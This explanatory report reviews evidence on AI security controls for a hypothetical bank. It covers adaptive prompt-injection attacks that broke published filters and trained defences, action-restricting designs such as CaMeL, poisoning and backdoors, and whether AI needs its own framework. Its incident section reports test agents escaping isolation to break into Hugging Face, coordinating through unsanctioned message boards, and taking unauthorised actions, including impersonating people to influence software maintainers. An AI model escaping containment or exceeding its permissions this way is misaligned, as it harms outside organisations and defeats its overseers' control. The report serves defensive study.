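
### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) to stop jailbreaks. In the automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. One version gave an attacking model 32 sessions of five tries each on every test case. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

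| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text in the prompt to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
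| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test to check each input | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The rate for MetaSecAlign was 2% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions.

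A rate of 96% means that an attacker who kept trying eventually succeeded in 96% of the test cases, not that 96 of every 100 hostile emails get through. The people in the competition, taken together, eventually beat every challenge. A program that attacked a subset of those challenges succeeded 69% of the time.

The scores in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each developer's own test procedure and those procedures differ. They also let the program that attacked the filters see each filter's confidence score, which a supplier could hide. They set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The results are strong evidence that the original near-zero scores meant little, but weaker evidence about how often an ordinary criminal would hijack the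 bank's assistant. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

### Why a good score on a fixed test can mislead

A fixed test measures a defence's average performance on a preselected set of attacks, but a real attacker can try any wording and needs only one that works. Developers often make this worse by training the defence on attacks much like those in the test, so the filter may learn the usual wording of an injection and little about what makes text harmful. Doing well on familiar cases is also worth less here than in most uses of machine learning, where future cases mostly resemble past ones, because attackers have a reason to make their attacks different.

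A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so any filter added to that model would have looked almost perfect. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect that developers have trained many newer models on this attack.

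Ma and colleagues measured how much difference a modest amount of adaptation makes. Their attacker had no access to the model's weights and didn't know which defence was running. It learned only whether each attempt had worked, and it got six rounds of revision. Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, success rates rose as follows:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
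| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's 28% is far below the 71% in the earlier study. The two teams used different models and test cases, but the attackers' resources probably explain much of the gap. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

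The attack's success also depended on how specific the user's request was. The adaptive attack beat PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and every detail, such as a new address to put on file, and 54.2% of the time when it left the action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A bank that reads only the overall figure could badly misjudge the risk for its own assistant, because its customers may make vaguer requests than benchmark writers do.

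Filters also block legitimate text. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model that Ma and colleagues tested. Those tasks contained few legitimate instructions from outside sources, whereas real websites contain many, such as a request to log in before paying.

### Newer models

Developers have also trained the models themselves to resist injected instructions, and the best ones have improved. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, whose data NIST's AI centre helped to analyse. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

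These rates count every attempt, including clumsy ones, so they can't be compared with the 90% figures above. The number of attempts also matters a great deal. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Attacks apparently succeed quickly in some situations and take many attempts in others. The bank would benefit from knowing which situations those are, and a single average doesn't show that.

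The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Another VentureBeat article reports that 7.03% of single attempts in coding succeeded against a later model, Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks may have improved, so these results don't necessarily mean the newer model is less resistant.

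Anthropic's tests of agents in a web browser measured the effect of training separately from that of the safeguards around the model. The attacker had 100 attempts at each environment.

| Model | Training alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards gave Opus 4.5 very little protection, although a bank using a checklist would have marked them as present. The improved safeguards worked much better against this attacker.

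The best recent result is for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, it reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts, an improvement on 5.5% for Opus 4.8. However, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2%, even if the bank's attackers are no better than Anthropic's. The figures were also published by Anthropic, which sells the model.

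Results like these go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeats of Gray Swan's competition up to August 2026. A bank that relies on a supplier's test should check the test's date and ask for attackers' success rate after many attempts as well as after one.

### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Some designers assume an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they focus on limiting the consequences. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025.

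Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the notes of a customer meeting and send the summary to her colleague Priya. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in the notes can affect that decision. CaMeL splits the work between two models. The first receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya. The second reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and before every action checks a rule, such as one against sending customer data outside the bank.

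Hidden text can still make the summary false, but it can't add a step to the program, however the attacker words it, because the text was never given to the model that wrote the program. This design is much closer to a parameterised query than a filter is, and an assessor can check it by reading the code.

The protection depends on the rules, though. *SPA* (2026) points out that somebody has to write a correct and complete policy for each tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor to CaMeL, objects that CaMeL's rules judge each action on its own, when it happens. A bank may also care about the order of actions, such as whether an approval comes before a payment.

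Narisetty and colleagues quote the results CaMeL's developers reported on AgentDojo. No injections of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded, and it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the task performance "comparable". CaMeL used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes this look too easy. By their count, only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. So they wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change and include a helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, an agent might have to fetch a login code from an email before it can pay. The table gives their results for agents built on GPT-4o. Tool Filter, Progent and DRIFT, like CaMeL, restrict what the agent may do.

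| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With this model and three others, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. An agent that does nothing can't carry out an attack, so the 0% attack rate here is weak evidence that CaMeL works. ProtectAI's filter had almost the same problem. Every defence that left the agent useful let through at least a quarter of the attacks, except DRIFT, which stopped nearly all of them but reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half.

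These tasks are an extreme case and AgentDojo's are an easy one, and a real assistant's work will fall somewhere between. The attacks were also the standard fixed ones, which Li and colleagues admit are weak against the latest models. They single out MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, as a more practical defence because it completed 55.0% of tasks and 9.0% of attacks succeeded against it, although adaptive attackers had beaten the same defence 96% of the time.

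Designs that restrict actions have resisted adaptive attacks better so far. Ma and colleagues rate CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the agent may do, let through 7.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini and reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points. So did ROPE, but some of the researchers who tested it also designed it.

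Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately, with a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. They wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and say that a stronger one might succeed. Nobody seems to have tested these designs as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested filters and training. The twelve defences that Nasr's team tested did not include CaMeL, which five of the team's members helped to design.

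There is some evidence that the loss of usefulness shrinks as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, also separates instructions from data in messages between agents. It lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

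In 949 attack cases per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues take this as a sign that the fixed attacks were too weak to show much about that model.

The bank can apply the principle without adopting any of these systems. The lookup tool that takes the customer's identity from the login is a small example. It doesn't make the assistant less useful, because no customer has a legitimate reason to open a stranger's account. But the principle limits what the assistant can do when the bank wants it to act on what it reads.

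### Poisoned data and backdoors

There is much less evidence on defences against poisoning, and reliable false alarm rates are hard to find. Nasr and colleagues cite studies in which researchers broke published defences against poisoning and backdoors. A detector's score on known triggers therefore deserves the same suspicion as a filter's score on known injections.

Cryptographic fingerprints catch practically every web page that an attacker has replaced since the dataset's publisher listed it, but they also flag every page that its owner has edited, even to correct a spelling mistake. If owners have edited a tenth of the pages, rejecting every changed page discards a tenth of the data.

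To find poison that was in the data from the start, the developer needs a detector that looks for unusual examples. In poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model, which learned from the equivalent of about 155 million documents. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of the clean documents in a set that size would flag about 1.55 million of them. Checking each for one minute would take one person more than 12 working years.

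The developer could delete everything flagged, since losing 1% of the training text would hardly affect a language model. If the detector also caught 60% of the poisoned documents, 100 of the 250 would remain, and the attack failed at that number in the experiments. But an attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents, two and a half times as many, and still have 250 left. A detector of this quality may therefore be worthwhile, but it is far from a guarantee against poisoning.

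Deleting odd examples is riskier for the bank's fraud model. Payments at market stalls are rare, so a detector might flag many of them as odd, and deleting them would make the model even worse at protecting stallholders. The bank should count how many examples the detector removes from each group before retraining the model.

The bank has fewer ways to find a backdoor in a finished model that somebody else trained. Finding one requires some assumption about the attack, so a scanner can look only for the kinds of trigger its makers thought of. If it finds nothing, those kinds are probably absent, but the model could still contain others.

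### Drift alarms

No published study seems to count how often drift alarms in working systems correspond to a real loss of accuracy, probably because an organisation can't judge an alarm without knowing the correct answers. An organisation that had those answers promptly would measure accuracy directly and have less need of the alarm.

Alarms based on the population stability index can miss real problems and can also go off when nothing is wrong. The index stayed at zero when thieves switched to small payments. Now suppose that in one month small payments rise from 50% to 70% of the total, medium payments fall from 30% to 10%, and large payments stay at 20%. The index is 0.29, which is usually read as a substantial change, and the engineers get their most serious alarm. But the model's error rate has fallen from 2.1% to 1.9%, because the model is more accurate on small payments than on medium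 ones.

Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. Suppose the bank tests 50 features every month, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. It can expect 30 false alarms a year. If the model deteriorates twice that year and the bank catches both, only two of its 32 alarms are right, or about 6%. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms will probably be slower to investigate the next one. A stricter test would reduce the false alarms caused by chance, but with ten million payments a month, even a trivial change in customers' habits will still trigger an alarm.

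Whether an alarm was right also depends on how the organisation measures accuracy. The hospital admissions model described earlier got better at ranking patients while its forecasts of bed numbers got much worse, so an alarm would have been right for the staff who had to find beds, even though it was false for the doctors.

### Do organisations that adopt a framework have fewer incidents?

All of these tests evaluate individual controls. A framework might still reduce incidents even if none of its controls is very strong, because it makes someone responsible for each risk. It might also produce a lot of documents without reducing incidents.

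No published study appears to compare organisations that adopted an AI security framework with similar ones that did not. Such a study would be difficult now. ETSI's standard is about a year old and NIST's profile is still a draft, so few organisations can have followed either for long. Public reports of AI incidents also often omit basic facts, and organisations don't agree on what counts as an incident.

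The study would also have to be large. If 5% of organisations had a serious AI incident each year and a framework halved that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 900 organisations that had adopted it and 900 that hadn't for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The recommendation to adopt a whole framework is therefore based on expert judgement and on evidence about its parts.

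### The evidence for Cyber Essentials

Evidence on ordinary security controls has had longer to accumulate, and some of the best-known figures come from the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme. Since 2014 the scheme has certified organisations with five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over user access, and protection against malware. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the designers chose these controls to stop internet attacks that use publicly known tools. They rejected other suggestions partly because each extra control would make certification harder and more expensive.

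In a 2024 speech published by the UK government, the minister for cybersecurity said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. "We can now prove" that the scheme works, she said. DSIT repeated the figure in 2026, as 92% fewer claims, and again called it proof. Read literally, the 2026 wording compares total claims, which would mean little when so few organisations are certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put the number of certified organisations at just over 31,000 out of more than five million eligible, or less than 1%.

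That tiny share is also the main reason to doubt the evidence, because firms that volunteer for a certificate are probably more careful than the rest to begin with. Suppose the scheme had no effect, but four in 1,000 careful firms made a claim each year, compared with 50 in 1,000 of the others. If only careful firms applied, certified firms would still make 92% fewer claims.

Carefulness alone seems unlikely to explain a difference that large, and being careful largely means already doing things like installing updates. So the controls probably prevent many claims. It is less clear how many claims the certificate itself prevents, because some certified firms would have had the same controls without it.

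Insurance claims are an imperfect measure as well. CyberSmart (2024), which sells certification, notes that a certificate often comes with free insurance. A firm that has forgotten about its free policy won't claim on it, even after an attack. CyberSmart also says the official evaluation used an earlier figure, 80% fewer claims, from the NCSC's 2023 review. The difference between 80% and 92% could come from new data or a different comparison.

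DSIT commissioned that evaluation from Pye Tait Consulting in 2023. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the evaluation found that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes. Some of the evidence is opinion. CyberSmart reports that 80% of the users surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. They may well be right, but having paid for certification could have biased their answers.

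Firms that were required to get certified could provide better evidence. If a large customer suddenly required certification from all its suppliers, researchers could compare the change in those suppliers' incidents with the change at similar suppliers to other customers. The minister said that organisations which require certification from their suppliers have fewer incidents through them, but these organisations may also choose their suppliers more carefully in other ways. Researchers would therefore still need to know when the requirement began, so they could compare incidents before and after it.

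## Does AI need its own security framework?

No studies have tested whether AI security frameworks reduce incidents, so people debating whether AI needs its own framework argue mostly from how models work and from individual incidents. Security vendors tend to favour frameworks and products built for AI, while standards bodies mostly want to extend what organisations already use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights non-profit, blames the best-known AI incidents of 2026 on neglect of basic security.

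### The case for purpose-built frameworks

Cisco argues that existing tools and processes don't address the new threats AI brings, so protecting AI takes a "paradigm shift" and products designed for the purpose. A December 2025 article in The Hacker News, a security news site, argues that ordinary access controls miss prompt injection, integrity controls miss poisoned training data, and input checks miss attacks written in plain English. An organisation could therefore apply every control its framework lists, pass its audit, and still be open to these attacks.

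This is largely right about the attacks, as EchoLeak showed. Vendors also argue they can move faster than standards bodies. Chang and colleagues complain that security measures become obsolete before organisations put them in place. Cisco says a dedicated product can be updated without waiting for developers to change the application.

Both publications have a commercial purpose. Cisco's white paper ends by inviting readers to a demonstration of its AI Defense product. The Hacker News article, contributed by one of the site's business partners, mentions growing demand for AI security certification courses and quotes the co-founder of a training company.

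But some organisations without a security product to sell also want dedicated guidance. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, has written a guide for healthcare organisations on data poisoning, drift and adversarial attacks. It includes templates for an AI threat model, an AI incident plan and a report to the board. A hospital with only a general framework would have to write these itself. According to HIPAA Journal, hospitals should use the guide together with their existing governance.

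### The case for extending existing frameworks

NIST's guidance on agents shows how much of agent security an existing framework can cover. NIST, NSA and CISA list ten technical measures in their October 2026 advice for organisations that train or test powerful agents. They cite outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework for eight of them, such as restricting an agent's network access, and NIST's guide to incident response for a ninth. The tenth, giving agents instructions that state their task and its limits, has no such reference.

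The measures are less familiar than their references make them look. Under one of the eight, organisations should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Companies have long assessed software for vulnerabilities, but few have had to assume that the software they are testing will itself look for them.

NIST is taking a similar approach to agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes a project to help organisations manage agents using familiar identity standards. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles, so the project also aims to improve the standards.

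ETSI's position is harder to classify because it counts AI security as part of cybersecurity but wrote a separate list of requirements for it. Organisations don't need a separate programme to follow that list. A bank, for example, can use the managers and staff of its ordinary security programme.

The vendors' position is also closer to this one than it sounds. Cisco compares its AI products to ordinary counterparts, such as prompt filters to website firewalls. The Hacker News article ends by advising organisations to treat AI security as an extension of their existing programmes.

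### The case for basic security

*EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that some of the world's largest technology companies failed to take basic precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. The models then broke into other organisations' websites, including Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and a site belonging to Australia's healthcare system. The paper adds that the companies monitored their tests so poorly that they discovered most of the incidents long afterwards.

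Two months earlier, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote in *EFF to Lawmakers* that stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face incident or made it less serious. The EFF wants lawmakers to concentrate on demonstrated risks and close the gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

Some governments give similar advice. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* warns that the most advanced AI makes known vulnerabilities, old systems and careless habits more dangerous. It tells agencies to fix long-neglected fundamentals and says they don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* reports that a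 statement from the US and its allies also stresses the basics. However, this advice is about attackers who use AI. It is good evidence that the bank should install its updates, but it has little bearing on how to protect the bank's fraud model from manipulation.

### Ultralytics, Nx and ChatGPT

One way to test these positions is to identify the control that would have prevented a real incident and check whether ordinary frameworks already include it. The Hacker News article presents three cases as evidence that they lack the necessary controls.

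Ultralytics is a software library for building AI systems. In December 2024, after the developers had reviewed the library but before it was published, attackers added code that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The article calls this an attack on the AI development pipeline, which ordinary supply-chain controls were not built to protect. But the malicious code was an ordinary program, and the attackers didn't manipulate a model. In a similar attack in 2020 that involved no AI, intruders altered the process that the company SolarWinds used to build its network-management software.

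The relevant controls restrict who can change the build process and compare the published package with the code that developers reviewed. NIST's general catalogue already has controls for the provenance and authenticity of components. The article is right that a customer's list of components wouldn't have revealed the attack, because the name and version looked genuine, but such lists have this weakness for all software.

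In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a general-purpose tool for building software. These versions leaked 2,349 credentials for GitHub, cloud and AI services. The malicious code used AI assistants on programmers' computers to help find the credentials, which was new, but it was already running on those computers and could presumably have searched them without help. Two ordinary controls would have helped. Better protection of the right to publish Nx would have addressed the cause, and keeping fewer credentials on programmers' computers would have reduced the losses.

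The article's third case supports its argument much better. In 2024, researchers disclosed flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT that let attackers use carefully worded prompts to extract information from users' conversations and stored memories. Password rules or malware scanners would not have helped, because the model was following text it should have ignored. Developers could have tested the model with hostile prompts and extended ordinary access control to limit what it could read and pass on.

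The article also says the organisations in all three cases had comprehensive security programmes and had passed their audits, but it doesn't identify the audits. Even if the claim is true, a company can pass an audit with a control that is documented but works badly.

### When developers' own agents reached outside systems

In the 2026 incidents, the agents were the attackers rather than the targets. The best-documented case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had controls meant to isolate them. The agents got past those controls, compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

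The test environment had no direct internet access, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, which OpenAI couldn't have patched. But OpenAI could have isolated the agents more strictly, or noticed sooner when they reached places they shouldn't have. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. This supports the EFF on monitoring, because alarms for unexpected outside connections are a long-established control and Hugging Face's ordinary defences caught the agents.

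Other weaknesses were also ordinary, such as credentials leaked online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The article also reports that part of OpenAI's response is to invest more in network isolation, patching, monitoring and access controls.

Still, a typical test plan would not cover some of what happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes hundreds of supposedly isolated agents coordinating through unsanctioned message boards. An engineer who had cut each agent off from the internet might not think to block communication between agents. NIST, NSA and CISA now recommend limiting that communication to intended channels, which applies ordinary network separation to a new problem.

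Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that leading Western commercial models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a Chinese model on its own computers to analyze more than 17,000 log entries. A security team that expects to use a model in an investigation should therefore check beforehand that the model won't refuse.

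A configuration mistake let Anthropic's Claude models reach outside systems during testing. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, ComplexDiscovery's summary of the developers' disclosures, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. The test machines had internet access, although the models were told in the prompt that there was none. Checking the connection before the tests could have prevented all six incidents.

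Finding them afterwards was harder. If Anthropic had reviewed 3,000 of the runs at random, it would have had about an 88% chance of missing all six. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Monitoring therefore has to cover every run, which in practice means automatic alarms.

A few other incidents belong in the comparison:

| Incident | What gave the opening | Control most likely to have prevented or limited it | Type of control |
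|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Attackers altered the library before publication | Protect the build and compare the package with reviewed code | Ordinary |
| ChatGPT, 2024 | The model followed hostile prompts | Limit what the model can read and pass on, and test it | Extended |
| Nx, 2025 | Attackers published malicious versions | Protect publishing rights and store fewer credentials | Ordinary |
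| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | A previously unknown flaw let agents out | Isolate agents more strictly and watch for outside connections | Extended |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Test machines had internet access by mistake | Check connections before testing | Ordinary |
| Meta, 2026 | An outside tester made a configuration mistake | Check connections before testing | Ordinary |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 2026 | The list of permitted sites was too broad | Shorten the list | Ordinary |
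| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | The institute allowed internet access on purpose | Limit which actions agents may take | Extended |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI took too few precautions, on the EFF's account | Restrict access and monitor the agent | Probably ordinary |

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the answers to its test on a public website without breaking into anything, so the failure spoiled the test but harmed no outsider. The Medicare case is the least certain. The EFF emphasises missing precautions, while the Federation of American Scientists describes a "rogue" agent that infiltrated the portal, and both could be accurate.

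Six of the nine incidents needed only ordinary controls, and the other three needed extensions of them. This supports the EFF and NIST more than it supports the vendors. But these are incidents that somebody noticed and publicised, so the two-thirds share can't be generalised to all of AI security. Getting a fraudulent payment past a fraud model leaves no public evidence, and neither does copying a competitor's model through its answers. The table has no cases of evasion, poisoning or model theft, which are the attacks that ordinary controls handle worst.

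### The model's own behaviour

If a company accidentally connects an ordinary test program to the internet, the program usually carries on with its test. In Anthropic's incidents, a configuration mistake gave Claude internet access, and Claude reached other organisations' systems. The incidents therefore required both the mistake and a model that would use the internet access.

Anthropic calls the incidents an operational failure rather than a failure of alignment (training a model to pursue what its developers intend). The company has an interest in that description, but there is evidence for it. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and it says none deliberately tried to escape. Yet some kept acting on the belief that they were in a simulation when the available evidence indicated they had reached real systems. The newest model in the review recognised that it had reached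 a real system and stopped. That suggests a model's behaviour can prevent harm even after a network control has failed, though one model's good conduct is a weak reason to rely on this.

The UK AI Security Institute's case is a clearer example because the institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a cyber test. The agents took 19 actions it had not authorised. In the most serious episode, an agent used false identities to try to influence people who maintain real software. The institute reports that these attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm. Blocking internet access would have made the test impossible.

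Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the risk begins well before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes him as saying that a capable model with the wrong aims will already cause harm "during training or internal evals". The article also reports another view, that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring help but don't solve the underlying problem. In its response, quoted by KQED, OpenAI named the need for better alignment, better protection during tests and better monitoring.

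The EFF could reply that an isolated agent can't harm outsiders, whatever it is trying to do. This is a strong reply for tests, because nobody needed the agents to reach Hugging Face. It is much weaker for the bank's customer assistant, which has to read strangers' messages and open accounts to be useful. The bank can restrict the assistant but can't isolate it, so it also has to consider how the model behaves when a message misleads it.

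### What a separate framework costs

A separate framework would repeat a lot of work. Of the 13 controls in the earlier comparison of the bank's systems, three were unchanged, eight were extended and only two were new. A complete AI framework would have to repeat the other 11 or refer the bank back to its ordinary framework. If it repeated them, one auditor might examine the fraud model's servers in March and another might ask for much of the same evidence in September.

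The two sets of rules could also conflict. One might require the bank to keep customers' prompts for a year for investigators, while the other might require it to delete them after 30 days. R Street (2025), an American think tank that favours limited regulation, says that overlapping US cybersecurity rules already duplicate and contradict one another. It was describing cybersecurity law in general, but a separate set of AI rules could easily add to the problem.

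Chang and colleagues reply that AI guidance is already fragmented and that a unified framework would help. It would help if other publishers withdrew theirs, but so far each has added its own, and the bank now has to read Cisco's as well.

Separate frameworks can also leave it unclear who is responsible for a risk. If the bank's AI team follows one framework and its network team follows another, the AI team may assume that the network team has blocked the assistant from sending data outside, while the network team assumes that the AI team has trained the assistant not to. EchoLeak exploited weaknesses in both kinds of defense. Similar confusion can arise between companies. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta incidents. A developer that hires such a firm should agree with it in advance on who will check the network connections.

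The EFF's concern about neglected basics applies here too. A bank that can fund only one project this year might buy a filter for prompt injections and postpone replacing an old server. The filter protects one assistant, and attackers who adapt have broken most of the filters that researchers tested. The old server could give an intruder access to the assistant, the fraud model and the accounts. Vendors can fairly reply that banks were neglecting old servers long before AI frameworks existed, and that a bank with perfect servers would still be vulnerable to a malicious email. But if the bank can't afford both projects, it still matters which one it does first.

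### What extension costs

Duties specific to AI can be overlooked in a long general list. Suppose the bank has 200 controls, ten of which concern its models, and an auditor checks a random 20 each year. The auditor has about a 34% chance of picking none of the ten, so in about one year out of three nobody from outside would look at the models. The bank could fix this by requiring the auditor to include some model controls every year. An overlay would help because it gives the auditor a short list of controls for one kind of system.

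Extending an existing framework can also be slow. NIST's profile was still a draft a year after its release, and its overlays have missed their planned dates, while companies have kept connecting agents to their systems. But a short addition on one subject is evidently easier to finish than a full revision. NIST, NSA and CISA published their advice on agents on 16 October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

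That advice is voluntary and covers only part of the problem. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies include practices for receiving reports from outsiders and coordinating with affected organisations, but developers can ignore them. A voluntary framework built for AI would have the same weakness, which is one reason the EFF is asking for changes to the law.

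The shortage of people who understand models may be the most serious drawback. In a survey that Cisco cites, only 45% of organisations said they had the resources and expertise to assess AI security comprehensively. Chang and colleagues report that 29% of companies consider themselves fully equipped against AI threats. Both figures are self-assessments published by a seller of AI security products, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the shortage is plausible. An auditor who knows only ordinary software can confirm that the bank tested its retrained fraud model, but may not notice that the test data included almost no payments at market stalls.

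Vendors present their products as part of the solution, but somebody at the bank still has to decide what a product should block and whether it works. A separate AI team could hire specialists, though they might know little about the bank's networks. The Hacker News article recommends building AI expertise within existing security teams instead. The bank could start by having an engineer who trains the fraud model and a security analyst review each new version together.
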